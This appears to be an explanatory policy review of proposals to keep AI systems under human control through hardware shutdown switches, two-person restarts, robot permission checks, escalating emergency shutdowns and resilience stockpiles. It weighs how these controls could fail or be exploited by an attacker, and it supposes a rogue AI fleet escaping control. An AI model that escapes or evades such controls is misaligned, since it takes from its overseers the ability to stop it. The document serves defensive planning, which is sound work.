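Gruetzemacher proposes that all large power plants and grids keep a physical shutdown control, operated by people, that a cyberattack alone cannot bypass. Restarting would require two authorised people on site. Robots would need regular permission from a system under human control and would stop if it lapsed. This check would be built into their hardware. He describes these as examples that engineers would have to work out in detail.

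Such controls can also stop robots that are working properly. If robots need permission every day, a rogue fleet stops within a day, but so does a healthy fleet when a fault or an attack disables the permission system. Weekly permission would give the owners time for repairs, but a rogue fleet could do harm for up to a week. Gruetzemacher wants automatic cut-offs to disconnect if someone tampers with them. This is the right design if the danger is an AI running the plant, but it helps an attacker that only wants the plant to stop.

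Requiring two people for each restart also slows recovery. Suppose a region has 500 substations and each needs a visit from two authorised people. If 20 pairs can each visit three a day, visiting them all takes more than eight days. With 100 pairs it takes less than two. A government that adopted the rule would have to train many more people than it needs on an ordinary day.

Gruetzemacher ranks emergency measures by the harm they do. The mildest affect at most one data centre. Stronger ones cut networks or disable robots across a region. The last resort is to shut down power and production over a wide area. This could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so he would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control. A worldwide internet shutdown would be particularly difficult, according to RAND work he cites. People would also have to remove the AI before restoring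 power, networks and production, or the danger would return.

Leaders will hesitate to use such measures if they expect mass deaths. Stocks of food and medicine and reserves of electricity would make a shutdown less harmful and so easier to order. They would also help in a war or natural disaster, so they would be easier to justify to voters who doubt that AI will ever attack.

Other proposals deal with preparation. Dubber and Lazar want paper copies of critical records, manual signalling and recovery plans that work without a network. They admit that most of their advice is old and that owners have neglected it because of its cost. Generous and colleagues want trained teams and equipment in place before an AI escapes control. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each AI system only the permissions its task requires, and testing beforehand whether one failure would set off others.

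Owners could add hand controls most cheaply while building a plant. A government that pays for backup factories could require such controls as a condition of funding, which would make the new sites, wherever they were, safer from an AI attacker than the old ones.
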